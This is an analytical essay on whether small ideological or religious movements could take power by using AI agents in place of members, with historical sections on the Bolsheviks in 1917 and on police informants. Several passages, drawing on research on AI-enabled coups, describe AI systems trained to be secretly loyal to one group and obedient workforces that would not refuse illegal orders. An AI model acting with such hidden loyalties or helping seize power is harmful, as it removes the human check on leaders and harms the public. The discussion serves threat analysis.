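# Ideological and religious vanguard movements using AI in place of human cadres

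## What movements use members for, and what AI agents might take over

In a vanguard movement, a small, disciplined core of people claims to lead a much larger class, nation or faith. The Bolsheviks, who took power in Russia in 1917, are the best-known example, and the Islamic State is a recent religious one. Such a core has always needed help to write and smuggle its newspaper, recruit workers or worshippers, keep the accounts, fight, and later staff the ministries. Until recently, all of that help came from humans, whom the leaders had to win over first.

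AI systems can now do part of this work, which raises the question of whether a small movement could take power by using them in place of members. If fifty committed people could produce as much as an organisation of fifty thousand, would they be close to running a country, or would they only be able to distribute more propaganda?

### Terms

Here, a movement is an organised group, violent or not, that seeks to remake a society according to a political or religious doctrine. The vanguard is its small core. A cadre is a trained, committed member who does the movement's organising work full time or nearly so. The much larger number of supporters who pay dues and come to marches are not cadres.

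An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, alone or with other agents. An example is a system that drafts a leaflet, translates it into six languages, posts it, reads the replies and revises the next leaflet. The term does not cover a chatbot that only suggests a slogan. Substitution means using AI agents for work that members would otherwise do.

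Where an agent runs matters a lot to a movement with enemies. If the movement rents a model from a provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers, the provider can see how the movement uses it and can refuse or cut off that use. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's servers. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian counted 368,944 text-generating models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 26 May 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). They think the newest ones are probably not far behind the models of the large AI firms.

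### The jobs

Most jobs that members have done combine work on information, physical work, and work that counts only because of who does it.

| Job | Work on information | Physical work | Depends on the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and translating | Articles, sermons, videos, translations | Printing and delivery, where paper still matters | A ruling that carries weight because of the cleric who gives it |
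| Recruiting | Finding likely recruits, answering their questions | Meetings | A friend or relative who has already joined |
| Vetting | Checking a newcomer's story against records | Watching the newcomer | A sponsor who stakes their own standing |
| Record-keeping | Nearly all of it | Hiding or destroying files | Very little |
| Raising money | Appeals, accounts, online fraud | Carrying cash, extortion | Donors' trust in whoever is asking |
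| Governing | Registers, tax demands, payrolls | Policing, repairs, clinics | Judges and officials whom people accept |
| Fighting | Planning, maps, intelligence reports | Nearly all of it | Willingness to be killed |
| Turning out in crowds | Announcing the time and place | Bodies in the street | All of it |

AI agents are clearly suited to the tasks in the information column. Extremist organisations once needed printing presses, secret distribution networks, translators and a dedicated media staff, as CSIS points out, and generative AI removes much of that cost. A movement could also give agents almost all of its record-keeping. Attending demonstrations is at the other extreme, because an agent can announce one to a million people but cannot be there in person.

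It is harder to predict whether AI agents could take over the jobs in between, such as recruiting. Radicalisation, the process of coming to accept violence for a political or religious cause, has often run through friends, family and congregations, and recruiters have often followed up an online contact with a meeting in person. CSIS thinks that extremist chatbots could act as mentors or confidants. A chatbot could certainly talk with thousands of people at once for months, but it is much less clear whether it could replace a relative who has already joined.

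Vetting has a similar problem. An agent can check a newcomer's story against a mass of records in an afternoon, but it has nothing to lose if the newcomer turns out to be secretly reporting to the police or an intelligence service. Members believe a human sponsor in good part because the sponsor does have something to lose. The same column of the table includes what scholars call costly commitments, sacrifices that show a member is sincere because an insincere person would not make them. The Iranian revolution tests how much such sacrifices matter.

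AI agents cannot take over members' physical work until robots can do it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research institute Forethought, includes robots in its forecasts. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. A defence ministry can order robots in bulk, but fifty people in hiding would have to buy them and find somewhere to store and charge them, which neighbours might notice.

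### How many agents would fifty people need?

Figures in the same report allow a rough estimate of how many agents could replace the missing people. An average American employee works about 1,800 hours a year, while an AI system can run for all 8,760. The 49,950 missing people would work about 90 million hours a year. A little over 10,000 agents, or about 205 per member, could cover those hours if they worked day and night with human speed and skill. If they thought ten times as fast as people, about 1,000 would be enough, or twenty per member. Twenty agents would be a lot for one person to manage, and 205 would be unmanageable unless some agents supervised others.

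The hardware needed is much harder to estimate. Estimates of the brain's computing power run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI matched the brain operation for operation, as Davidson and colleagues assume, 10,000 agents would need between about 130 and 1.3 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. No secret organisation could own 1.3 million chips, but 130 would fit in a rented room, and they find the low end more plausible.

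So the fifty could perhaps get those hours of work from AI agents. This calculation doesn't cover the quality of the work, which has to be judged from the trials of agent-run organisations.

### The check that other people provide

Davidson and colleagues write about coups, not sects or revolutionary parties, but they start from an old observation that even a dictator depends on other people. Soldiers supply the force, civil servants carry out the orders, and workers produce what the state lives on, and any of them can refuse. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, the two most senior officials of the US Justice Department left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Corporate whistleblowers go to the press, and soldiers have often declined to join a coup. Power stays somewhat spread out because leaders need enough of these people to cooperate.

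A project can need a very large number of willing people. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives figures of 130,000 for the Manhattan Project at its peak and 1.5 million for running Amazon. Hadshar says in an interview with 80,000 Hours that anyone who wants to launch a coup or invade a country needs a great many others to cooperate, which limits how crazy the project can be.

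Sufficiently capable AI would remove the limit. Someone could build a workforce with what Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty, meaning that every copy serves one person or one small group. It would not strike, resign or call a journalist unless its developers had trained it to refuse illegal orders, which is one of the remedies Davidson and colleagues propose. Strikes and civil disobedience by everyone else would also be less effective, since AI could do the strikers' jobs. In AXRP's *46* (2025), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with how it governed. With powerful enough AI, such a government might have replaced the people who refused to cooperate.

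Davidson also says in that interview that people who grab power today need an ideology or justification that supporters can rally behind, which keeps them from being completely brazen about it. If that is right, a movement's members restrain its leaders as well as serve them. Cadres who joined for land reform, or for the faith, may refuse to go along when the leadership turns to something else. In a movement of fifty people and 10,000 obedient agents, only the fifty people could refuse.

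The argument depends on AI that beats top human experts at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and similar tasks. The April 2025 paper described such systems as still in the future, though plausibly within five or ten years. A movement could replace clerks and translators with far less capable agents, but it could not replace an army with them.

### Why insiders are better placed than movements

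Davidson and colleagues think an AI-enabled coup would most likely come from the leaders of frontier AI companies, heads of state or military officers. They never directly compare these people with outside movements, but their reasons can be inferred, because every route they describe starts from a position that outsiders don't hold.

A head of state can openly push for the AI systems in the ministries and the army to obey the head of state, with at least an arguable claim to legality. Opponents may have good AI of their own, but as Davidson explains on AXRP, they cannot load it onto military robots that the government controls, and it has no legal authority to act for a government office. The head of an AI company could have the company's models trained to be secretly loyal to someone else while appearing to serve a customer, such as the army. The company also has its best models before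 anybody else does, and a government would have to intervene heavily in AI development to get the same exclusive access.

A sect with a downloaded model has none of this, because everyone else can use the same model, including the police. Hadshar tells 80,000 Hours that if AI made everybody more capable, there might be little reason to worry about concentrated power. The worry comes from unequal access, because richer actors can buy more computing power and so more labour. On the same assumptions that give the fifty their 10,000 agents in the sums above, the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion agents by 2030.

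Still, the bigger side does not always win a coup. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to end up with the winner. Plotters therefore succeed by convincing the army that they have already won, typically by capturing a radio station and announcing their victory, and a small minority of the forces can be enough. Singh's plotters also had troops in key buildings to back up the broadcast. The fifty have no troops, so a flood of convincing output would probably not be enough to create the same belief.

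A movement would have a better chance of gaining access through believers who already hold the right posts. Davidson and colleagues list furthering an ideology as a possible motive for a coup, and they think major foreign adversaries will probably have some insiders in each other's top AI projects. A movement might manage the same, and a few well-placed members could then be worth more to it than any number of AI agents.

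### Reasons to expect less, and a reason to care anyway

Researchers who study terrorism have much more modest expectations. CSIS expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Clandestine groups are cautious about new tools because a method that fails can expose the whole network. Guns and a few types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade because they work. Sophisticated operations also need trust, coordination, money and experience, and CSIS argues that AI does not replace these.

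Yet the same brief acknowledges that AI lets smaller groups do things that used to take more people, a mild form of the substitution claim. The two positions are easier to reconcile given that the brief is mainly about terrorism. A movement that means to govern needs many more clerks than a terrorist cell does, so AI should save it more labor. It also needs more of the trust and experience that AI does not supply.

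A stricter way to judge the technology is to separate its capability (what it can do for a group), its availability (how easily the group can get and use it) and its effect (what it changes in the world or in people's minds). Generative AI is capable wherever speed and volume matter most, as in propaganda. It is readily available almost everywhere, but in 2025 only 13 per cent of people in Chad and under 20 per cent in Mozambique were online, and both countries face severe terrorist threats.

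The case is weaker on whether the agents' output would have much effect. People are hard to persuade, and they filter what they read through their existing beliefs and the people around them. If everyone can produce endless text, attention becomes scarce, for extremists as much as for advertisers. Platforms also look for terrorist content. CSIS cites Meta's claim to have nearly 40,000 people working on safety and security, and finding such content is part of their job, so the fifty would face a staff almost as large as their hypothetical one. Jihadist movements have an extra difficulty, since their followers look to recognised religious authorities and may think less of a sermon from a machine. These are all doubts about persuasion, and they hardly affect the case for using agents to do bookkeeping.

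Even a small chance of success matters because of what fanatical movements have done with power. Fanaticism here means absolute certainty combined with hatred of an enemy group and a readiness to use any violence for the cause. By a rough count, it was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Lenin, Mao and Iran's revolutionary clerics all came to power through coups or revolutions.

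Fanatics have serious handicaps. They make enemies of possible allies because they see anything short of full agreement as betrayal. They lose talented people, as Nazi Germany lost many of its Jewish scientists. Dogma also spoils their judgement. The Islamic State used resources to hold Dabiq, a Syrian town of little strategic value, because a prophecy placed the final battle there. Replacing members with AI agents might ease the problems with allies and talent, since a movement that needs fewer people is harmed less by repelling them. It probably would not cure the bad judgement, since obedient agents would have helped to defend Dabiq.

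Such general arguments can't settle much, so it is better to ask the same four questions of actual movements. What work did the members do? What else did they give, whether money, reputation or their lives? Which of these things could AI agents supply? And what decided the outcome? The outcome may have had little to do with the movement's own organisation. Some movements won during a state breakdown, when a government can no longer pay, command or rely on its army, police and officials. In those cases, a bigger staff, human or artificial, may not have made the difference.

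## The Bolsheviks in 1917

At the start of 1917 the Bolsheviks had about 24,000 members in an empire of more than 150 million people, and ten months later they formed its government. This makes them the obvious example for anyone who thinks a tiny vanguard can take over a country. But the party also grew enormously in those ten months, and historians still argue about whether it won power because of its small core or its mass following.

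### Lenin's newspaper

In 1901 Russia's Marxists belonged to scattered local circles that often knew little about each other. Lenin (1901), in *Where to Begin?*, proposed to join them up through one political newspaper for the whole empire. It would be a "collective organiser" as well as a source of propaganda. He compared it to the scaffolding round a building, which lets the builders talk to each other and divide up the work.

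A regular newspaper needs people in every town to send reports and hand out copies. These local agents have to keep in contact, follow national politics and get used to doing a fixed task on time. Their network then becomes the basic structure of a party. People who have learned to work together on the newspaper can support a student demonstration now and a peasant uprising later.

The newspaper was supposed to build the party largely because the hard work of producing it would train people. If AI agents had written it and sent it straight to every reader, the news would have travelled faster, but nobody would have gained that training.

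Lenin thought the autocracy was much more likely to collapse under a spontaneous outburst or an unforeseen political crisis than to be brought down by such an organisation. He wanted a party that was ready when the collapse came.

A year later, in *What Is to Be Done?*, Lenin (1902) wrote that professional revolutionaries would run the network. They would be cadres in the full sense, trained for the work and doing nothing else. He wanted them clearly separated from the broad workers' organisations around them, and argued that putting the secret jobs in fewer hands would let those organisations do more. The newspaper plan had already alarmed a rival journal, *Rabocheye Dyelo*, which asked, in a passage Lenin quotes, how the party should react to being "completely subordinated to an autonomous editorial board".

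The historian Lars Lih argues in *Scotching the myths about Lenin's 'What is to be done'* (2010) that Lenin's model was the German Social Democratic Party, a mass party with hundreds of publications and its own choirs and cycling clubs. Lenin wanted as much of that as the Russian police would allow. Textbooks, by contrast, have often treated the 1902 pamphlet as the blueprint for a closed elite that would do the workers' thinking for them. Lih translates "professional revolutionary" as "revolutionary by trade", someone who knows the job as a good worker knows a craft. He also points out that the whole Russian underground adopted the term, including Lenin's opponents.

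The underground's word *konspiratsiia* is another source of confusion. According to Lih, it meant the rules for not getting arrested, which were there to help spread information widely. For workers elsewhere to hear about a strike in one town, someone had to write a report, get it to Geneva for printing and smuggle the newspaper back into Russia. The rules were far from perfect, since a police spy, Roman Malinovsky, reached the Central Committee.

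*One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2010), a critical reply to Lih in the journal *Historical Materialism*, accepts that Lih's portrait of Lenin is more accurate than the textbook one, but disputes the new translation and Lih's account of how much Lenin worried about the workers. Lih still seems to be right on the question of a closed elite. Lenin's theory called for a small core within a large movement, never as a substitute for one. In a passage that Milestone Documents' *Vladimir Lenin* reproduces, Lenin wanted the smallest possible number of people to handle the secret work, but he denied that these few would "think for everyone" and expected the crowd itself to produce them.

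### From the underground to a majority

In February 1917, crowds and mutinous soldiers in Petrograd, as St Petersburg was then called, brought down the tsar. The speed of his fall surprised most professional revolutionaries, including the Bolsheviks. A Provisional Government, at first mainly liberal, was to govern until voters could elect a Constituent Assembly to design a permanent political system. Meanwhile, workers and soldiers chose their own councils, called soviets, and the Petrograd Soviet could in effect veto the government's decisions.

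The Bolsheviks could now recruit openly, and they dropped their old selectiveness without any recorded debate. Nobody knows exactly how fast the party grew.

| Date | Members | Origin of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| January 1917 | 23,600 | Official Soviet figure |
| April 1917 | 79,000 | Credentials commission of the party conference |
| April 1917 | 40,000 to 46,000 | Recalculations in the 1920s |
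| October 1917 | 400,000 | Yakov Sverdlov, to the Central Committee |
| October 1917 | 350,000 | Soviet estimate of 1967 |
| January 1918 | 115,000 | Recalculation in the 1920s |
| March 1918 | 300,000 | Sverdlov, to the party congress |
| March 1918 | 390,000 | Later official Soviet figure |

Sverdlov, one of the party's chief organisers, had a motive to exaggerate in October because he was arguing for an immediate seizure of power. Over the next four months his figure fell by 100,000, even though he said the party had kept growing. The low recalculations may leave out people who signed up in the excitement and never came back. Many local branches also had not yet separated from the Mensheviks, the rival wing of Russian Marxism, so it was not always clear who counted as a Bolshevik. But even by the lowest estimate, the party grew almost fivefold in a year.

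Newcomers did much of the local organising. Most branches that answered a questionnaire for the party congress in August said they relied wholly or mainly on working-class activists, and several had no intellectuals at all. In Grozny, two or three party workers went round the factories setting up cells, and all the branch's speakers were workers. AI agents could have helped a branch with no teachers or students to draft leaflets and keep its books. But the job of starting a cell inside a factory went to people who could walk in and talk to the workers.

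This growing party was hard to control. In early July, armed soldiers, sailors and workers took to the streets of Petrograd in what became known as the July Days. The historian Alexander Rabinowitch (2010) attributed the rising to popular frustration, which the party's Petersburg Committee and its Military Organisation (the branch that worked among soldiers) encouraged against the wishes of the Central Committee. The rising failed. The government accused Lenin of being a German agent, he went into hiding, and many leading Bolsheviks went to jail.

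In July Lenin gave up on the soviets, where moderate socialists still had the majority, and wanted the party to prepare for power without them. Party leaders in Petrograd resisted because they knew how attached workers and soldiers were to these councils. At the end of August General Lavr Kornilov, the army's commander-in-chief, attempted a right-wing coup, and Bolsheviks in the soviets helped organize the forces that stopped him. The party's popularity soared, and it soon had majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets. The revolutionary and historian Victor Serge records that the Petrograd Soviet elected Leon Trotsky its president on 25 September. This office would have been much less useful to the party if it had abandoned the soviets in July, as Lenin wanted.

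In mid-September Lenin wrote from Finland to demand an uprising at once, and the Central Committee brushed the demand aside. On 10 October he came to argue the case in person, and ten of the twelve members present voted to put insurrection on the agenda. When the Petrograd leaders looked into it, they concluded that the party was not technically ready. They also found that workers and soldiers would not generally rise before the national Congress of Soviets, which was due to meet on 25 October. (Russia's calendar ran 13 days behind the Western one, where this was 7 November.)

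### The garrison

The government gave the Bolsheviks an opening when it announced that it would send most of the Petrograd garrison to the front. Tens of thousands of soldiers now had a strong personal reason to want a different government. On 9 October the Petrograd Soviet set up a Military Revolutionary Committee to monitor these troop movements. Bolsheviks dominated the committee, but it acted in the name of the Soviet and presented everything it did as defence against a counter-revolution.

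The committee then took over the garrison more or less openly. Delegates from the units met and went through which units would join an insurrection. According to *Marx's Theory of Revolutions*, a blog that retells Trotsky's history of the revolution, only one cavalry regiment and a military school were against. A few smaller units declared themselves neutral or loyal to the moderates, and the rest, including all the infantry regiments, would join if the Soviet gave the order. Trotsky was a partisan witness, but the regiments later failed to defend the government, which supports his account.

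The Peter and Paul Fortress, across the river from the Winter Palace, is an example of how the committee dealt with a unit whose loyalty was in doubt. Its soldiers had supported the moderate socialists, and its commander resisted the commissar whom the committee sent. Trotsky and other speakers went there to address the soldiers and, according to Counterfire, a British socialist site, won them over. This gave the committee the fortress's artillery and made 100,000 rifles available to the Red Guards, the armed workers' detachments.

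Soldiers as well as leaders pushed for insurrection. In Kazan, on the Volga, the insurrection succeeded before it had begun in Petrograd. Serge reports that one local militant asked another what they would have done if the Petrograd rising had failed. The other replied that they could not have refused power, because the garrison would not have let them.

Early on 24 October Alexander Kerensky, the head of the government, tried to curb the left, and the committee responded by sending forces across the city to take bridges, stations and the telephone and telegraph exchanges. Rabinowitch argues that the Bolshevik leaders in Petrograd kept to measures they could call defensive until shortly before dawn on 25 October, when they began an open attempt to overthrow the government after Lenin arrived and intervened. By the following night the ministers in the Winter Palace were under arrest.

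Estimates of how many people took part vary, but all are small for a city of some two million, and most of Petrograd carried on as normal. Leftcom, a left-communist site, puts about 20,000 Red Guards, sailors and soldiers outside the Winter Palace against at most 3,000 defenders, with no more than 15 people killed from 24 to 26 October. *Extent of Oct Revolution and Historiography*, a student's revision notes on Get Revising, gives a figure of 10,000 to 15,000 in the square, many of them bystanders, and cites Trotsky's estimate that at most 25,000 to 30,000 people took an active part in total.

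### Did a thousand men do it?

The Italian writer Curzio Malaparte thought the crowd played an even smaller part than these figures suggest. In his *The Bolshevik Coup d'Etat and Trotsky's Tactics of Insurrection* (1931), about a thousand picked workers, soldiers and sailors take Russia's capital. For the ten days before, they rehearse unarmed and in broad daylight, wandering through the telephone exchange and the post office in groups of three or four to memorise the layout and work out how to get in quickly. Trotsky divides the city into sections and assigns each to a gang of soldiers and technicians. One group of 160 men gets a railway station. Three sailors walk into the main power plant, where the manager mistakes them for the guard he has been requesting for five days.

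Malaparte's Trotsky ignores the ministries, which the government has garrisoned, and seizes the "technical services" of electricity, telephones, railways and water, leaving the ministers in office but unable to govern. He also rejects his colleagues' plan for a general strike because he thinks the chaos in the city will serve the same purpose.

If this were right, the movement of fifty people and its AI agents would benefit greatly. Mapping buildings and power cables, dividing a city into sections and timing the moves are mostly information work, so a small team could hand much of it to software.

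There are good reasons to distrust Malaparte. He gathered his material on a visit to Russia in early 1929, more than eleven years after the event, and he writes whole scenes of dialogue like a novelist. He gives the Mensheviks the majority at the Congress of Soviets, although by Rabinowitch's account a large majority of the delegates were ready to vote for an all-socialist soviet government. More seriously, even in his own story, a thousand men could take the exchanges because the much larger garrison let them. When Lenin complains that the attack on the Winter Palace came late, Malaparte's Trotsky replies that he had to be sure the garrison would not rescue the government, and had to give the soldiers time to change sides.

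The real Trotsky also disagreed with the fictional one. In a chapter on "the art of insurrection", he wrote that conspiracy had to be subordinate to mass insurrection, though he also thought the masses could not take power without a conspiracy.

Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (1968) gave a more careful general account of how a few people can take power. It defines a coup as the "infiltration of a small but critical segment of the state apparatus" (quoted in Quinlivan, *Coup-Proofing*, 1999), which the plotters then use to push the government out of the rest. This is much more demanding than Malaparte's version, because the plotters need part of the state on their side before they start. October partly fits the definition. The garrison was a critical segment of the state, and the Bolsheviks used it to displace the government, but it was not small, and they won it over mainly through open meetings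 and an elected council.

Rabinowitch's explanation starts from those meetings. He grew up among Russian émigrés who all regarded October as a coup by a small group of fanatics, and changed his mind after reading the party's minutes and newspapers. In his account, the Bolsheviks won because their programme of peace, land, bread and soviet power was popular, and because the party was open, argumentative and quick to notice what workers and soldiers would tolerate. Steve Smith, in *Year One in Petrograd*, credits Rabinowitch with showing that workers and soldiers in the capital backed the action, but calls his argument about the party's flexibility more contentious.

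Rabinowitch has much better evidence than Malaparte on the main point. Mass support explains why almost nobody fought for Kerensky, why the leaders waited for the Congress, and why a rising that failed in July could succeed in October. Malaparte is right that only a few people carried out the seizure, and that they took the city's communications as well as its palaces. The flexibility argument is harder to judge, because the loose structure that kept the party in touch with the factories also helped cause the July fiasco.

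The small core did decide who would govern afterwards. The arriving delegates mostly wanted a coalition of socialist parties, and Rabinowitch thinks they would almost certainly have got one. Lenin insisted on removing the government before the Congress opened to prevent this. The prospect of a broad coalition then collapsed, and even the Left Socialist Revolutionaries, the Bolsheviks' closest allies, refused for the time being to join a new government, so the cabinet was entirely Bolshevik. Lih (2025), in *Interview with Lars T. Lih*, stresses that the Congress was entirely legitimate under the rules of the soviet system. That is a fair point about its authority, but Lenin had still changed the choice it faced.

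### "Deployable" members

The closest older idea to an AI cadre comes from the American sociologist Philip Selznick, whose book *The Organizational Weapon* (1952) tried to explain how communist parties achieved so much with so few people. In Selznick's account, a "combat party" turns the members of a voluntary association into "disciplined and deployable political agents". It can assign them to work that an ordinary party would have to persuade its members to do.

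According to Herbert Blumer's *Review of The Organizational Weapon*, the party indoctrinates and trains its members, cuts them off from outside influences and forbids argument about its aims. It then sends them into trade unions, youth groups and veterans' organisations to gain access, neutralise rival leaders, get people to accept their authority and finally mobilise the whole group for the party's ends. A few dozen members could steer an organisation of thousands in this way.

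A movement can deploy an AI agent from the first day, without the indoctrination and isolation from friends that a human recruit needs, and can reassign it in seconds. The agent could also help with some of the four tasks, for example by researching a rival or drafting motions for a meeting. But it can't readily stand for branch secretary. The members Selznick describes gained their power by holding posts in organisations full of other people, who would probably notice if an AI held the post.

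Critics have also questioned the theory itself. Blumer, who admired the book, complained that it paid too little attention to the many cases in which these tactics failed, so it is hard to know how well they usually worked. In *Old Fables in New Jargon*, a hostile Marxist review, Harris (1952) accused Selznick of attributing the practices of Stalin's time to Lenin's party, which had allowed factions and open criticism. Harris had a political motive, but Rabinowitch's account of 1917 supports him for that year.

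The Bolsheviks may have won partly because their members were not fully deployable. Rabinowitch has repeatedly considered whether they could have taken power in mid-September, when Lenin first demanded it, and has always concluded that they would have suffered a worse defeat than in July. The Central Committee saved the party from that defeat by ignoring Lenin. Thousands of perfectly obedient agents would have started the uprising when he demanded it. They might well have warned him first if he had asked, but he could have ignored a warning much more easily than a committee that refused to act.

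### Holding power

Taking Petrograd required perhaps 30,000 active people and a garrison that stood aside. Governing Russia required far more, but Rabinowitch found that the Bolsheviks came to power with no worked-out plan for how to govern and improvised from one emergency to the next. Lenin had supposed that management was mostly routine bookkeeping, which any literate person could master. That belief would be more reasonable for someone with AI agents than it was for Lenin.

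The Bolsheviks' first problem was that most voters had chosen other parties. In the elections to the Constituent Assembly, which began in November 1917, they won about a quarter of the vote, well behind the Socialist Revolutionaries, the main peasant party. But they won nearly half the vote in Petrograd and Moscow, and more than half among the soldiers on the two fronts closest to the capital. Their support was strongest where they could most easily turn it into force. When the Assembly met in January 1918, armed guards closed it after a single session. The "mass support" in Rabinowitch's account was therefore real, but it came from the cities and part of the army.

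Many civil servants and bank employees then stopped work rather than serve the new government, and for a while the State Bank would not hand over money. AI agents could have done much of the strikers' work, but without them the Bolsheviks ended up relying on the old staff. The revolution had replaced the ministers, but by the summer of 1918 more than half of the officials in the central ministries were people who had held administrative jobs before the October Revolution.

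The organisations that used force grew fastest. The Cheka, the new political police, started in December 1917 with a few dozen people and had well over 100,000 by 1921, counting its troops. The Red Army reached about five million on paper by the end of 1920. Most of its soldiers were peasant conscripts, many of whom deserted. Tens of thousands of former tsarist officers helped to command them, supervised by party commissars. The party had grown to more than 700,000 members by March 1921, about thirty times its size before the revolution. Some of these people did paperwork that software could now do, but the government was also feeding its cities by taking grain from peasants at gunpoint, which required armed men willing to go into the villages.

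## Informants and defectors: the Okhrana's spies and AI agents in place of members

The police or an intelligence service might recruit any member of a secret movement as an informant, someone who secretly reports to them and can quickly expose an organization that took years to build. Fischer (1997), in the preface to a CIA collection on the Okhrana, the tsar's political police, cites an estimate that it had 150 agents inside the main opposition parties by 1909. AI agents look attractive compared with human members because the police can't bribe software or threaten it with exile. But a movement that relies on them still has to worry about the company that hosts them, the material they read, and its few remaining human members.

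### Malinovsky

Roman Malinovsky, a metalworker and gifted speaker, was secretary of one of St Petersburg's biggest trade unions from 1906 to 1909. In 1910, after an arrest in Moscow, he offered his services to the police. Two years later he was on the Bolshevik Central Committee and led the party's six deputies in the Duma, the Russian parliament.

Badayev, another of the six Bolshevik deputies, describes in *The Bolsheviks in the Tsarist Duma* how the police worked to get Malinovsky elected. Malinovsky's criminal record barred him from standing, so they helped him get a false certificate by bribery. Candidates also needed six months' service at their factory, and when his foreman threatened to dismiss him a few weeks short of that, the police kept the foreman in prison until the election was over. They then paid Malinovsky 500 rubles a month, and later 700. The director of the police department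 met him in private rooms at restaurants and went through a list of questions.

Much of what Malinovsky sold the police was paperwork. He reported on the finances of *Pravda*, the party's newspaper, so the police could fine it when that would hurt most. He handed over lists of its donors and subscribers, and once let the police director copy from the deputies' files. He also betrayed people who trusted him. When Yakov Sverdlov escaped from exile, Malinovsky helped him over a wall to avoid the police, then phoned them with the address of his next hiding place.

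Several Bolsheviks suspected Malinovsky. Spartacus Educational's *Roman Malinovsky* recounts that when Nikolai Bukharin and a colleague asked for a party court to examine him, Lenin called their conduct worse than treason and threatened to expel them. According to Fischer, Lenin also gave Malinovsky the job of investigating another suspected spy. The police finally removed him in May 1914, when a new deputy interior minister sent him abroad with a final payment of 6,000 rubles. His fellow deputies, who still had no proof that he was a spy, compared him to a sentry deserting his post. The proof came out after the revolution, and when he returned to Russia in 1918, the Bolsheviks tried and shot him.

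Lenin admitted in *"Left-Wing" Communism* (1920) that Malinovsky had betrayed "scores and scores" of the best comrades. But he argued that Malinovsky also had to earn the party's trust by helping to set up its legal newspapers, which won over tens of thousands of people. Lenin had protected Malinovsky, so he had an obvious reason to play down the damage. Still, the party survived and took power, even though the Okhrana had penetrated it so thoroughly that Fischer calls the police files the only reliable record of its early history. The party had deputies, a newspaper and supporters in many towns, and no single informant could hand over all of them.

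An AI agent could have kept *Pravda*'s subscriber list and accounts, and the police could not have recruited it by offering a second salary. But it could not have held Malinovsky's seat in the Duma, which made him so valuable to the police.

### Azef and the man who caught him

Yevno Azef was a student in Germany in 1893 when he wrote to the Okhrana offering to inform on his fellow students for money. Ten years later he was running the Combat Organisation, the assassination unit of the Socialist Revolutionaries. In 1904 he organised the murder of the interior minister, whose own police were paying Azef. In 1905 he organised the murder of the tsar's uncle and informed on 17 of his subordinates. The two murders gave him such prestige that hardly anyone in the party could imagine he was a spy.

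*The Sherlock Holmes of the Revolution* (Kronenbitter, 1967), an article in the CIA's in-house journal, describes how a fellow revolutionary exposed Azef. In 1905 a veiled woman delivered a letter naming Azef and Tatarov as police spies in the party. The party dismissed the charge against Azef as a police trick and, at Azef's urging, had Tatarov killed. Vladimir Burtsev, a magazine editor who kept his own files on revolutionaries and policemen, found it suspicious that Azef had pushed so hard for the killing. He noticed that only Azef knew the plans of every team, and that Azef always escaped when the police arrested the others. Then an Okhrana defector told Burtsev about an agent code-named Raskin, and the details fitted only Azef.

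When Burtsev accused Azef of being a police spy, the party put Burtsev on trial instead, and one of the judges suggested that Burtsev should kill himself. His case held up only because he had managed to meet Alexei Lopukhin, a dismissed police chief, on a train to Cologne and get him to confirm Azef's name. The party sentenced Azef to death in January 1909, but a minority who still hoped he was innocent won a delay, and he escaped.

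Burtsev's work consisted largely of comparing arrests, journeys and who had known what. AI agents would be very good at this, and might have identified Azef as an informant years earlier. That might not have helped much, though, because the party already had a written accusation against him in 1905 and refused to believe it.

### Stakeknife

The Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland, had an Internal Security Unit to hunt for informants. From the late 1970s into the 1990s, the British Army had an agent inside that unit, code-named Stakeknife. Operation Kenova, a police investigation that began in 2016, recovered 3,517 of his intelligence reports. According to a summary the Police Service of Northern Ireland published in December 2025, he met his handlers about once a week. They paid him tens of thousands of pounds, helped him buy a property, and told him how badly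 the intelligence world would miss him if he stopped.

Operation Kenova's *Final Report* describes prosecution files that implicated him in 14 murders and the abduction of 15 other people. The security forces repeatedly failed to act on his reports, apparently because they put protecting him ahead of saving the victims. In 2024, The Independent reported the investigators' interim finding that he probably caused more deaths than he prevented.

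The hunt for informants also hurt the IRA's own side. Operation Kenova's interim report (2024) found that some of the people the unit accused had never worked for the security forces. Accusations often arose from disputes over rank or criminal business, and occasionally from an extramarital affair. The IRA routinely questioned members of its own community whom the police had arrested and released.

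The Army could not have paid an AI vetting system to work for it, and the system would have had no affairs to cover up. But it would still make mistakes, which matter a lot when informants are rare. Suppose ten of a movement's thousand members are informants, and the system catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It would accuse nine informants and about fifty loyal members. Punishing all of them would damage the movement more than some informants do.

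### The records that leaders need

The political scientist Jacob Shapiro explained in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013) why such groups are so easy to penetrate. Leaders have to delegate violence and money to people whose aims differ slightly from their own. Some members kill more people than is politically useful, and others pocket the funds. To control them, leaders need reports, receipts and regular communication, and the police can capture or intercept any of these. If leaders cut back on paperwork to stay safe, they lose control of their members.

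*Pravda* could not run without its subscriber list, which Malinovsky, an Okhrana informant, could sell. The Combat Organisation had the same problem with oversight, because it needed someone to coordinate its teams, and the man who did so, Azef, was also an informant.

AI agents would solve part of this problem, since they don't skim funds and have no personal appetite for violence. But somebody would still have to check their work, because they make mistakes and misread instructions. Agents that carry out long tasks also usually keep extensive records, so the police would have far more files to seize.

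### How big can a clean group be?

A simple calculation shows why shrinking is so tempting. Suppose each member independently turns informant with probability *p*. The chance that a group of *n* people contains no informant is then (1−*p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent, it falls quickly as the group grows:

| Members | Chance of no informant | Average number of informants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 0.1 |
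| 50 | 60.5% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 |

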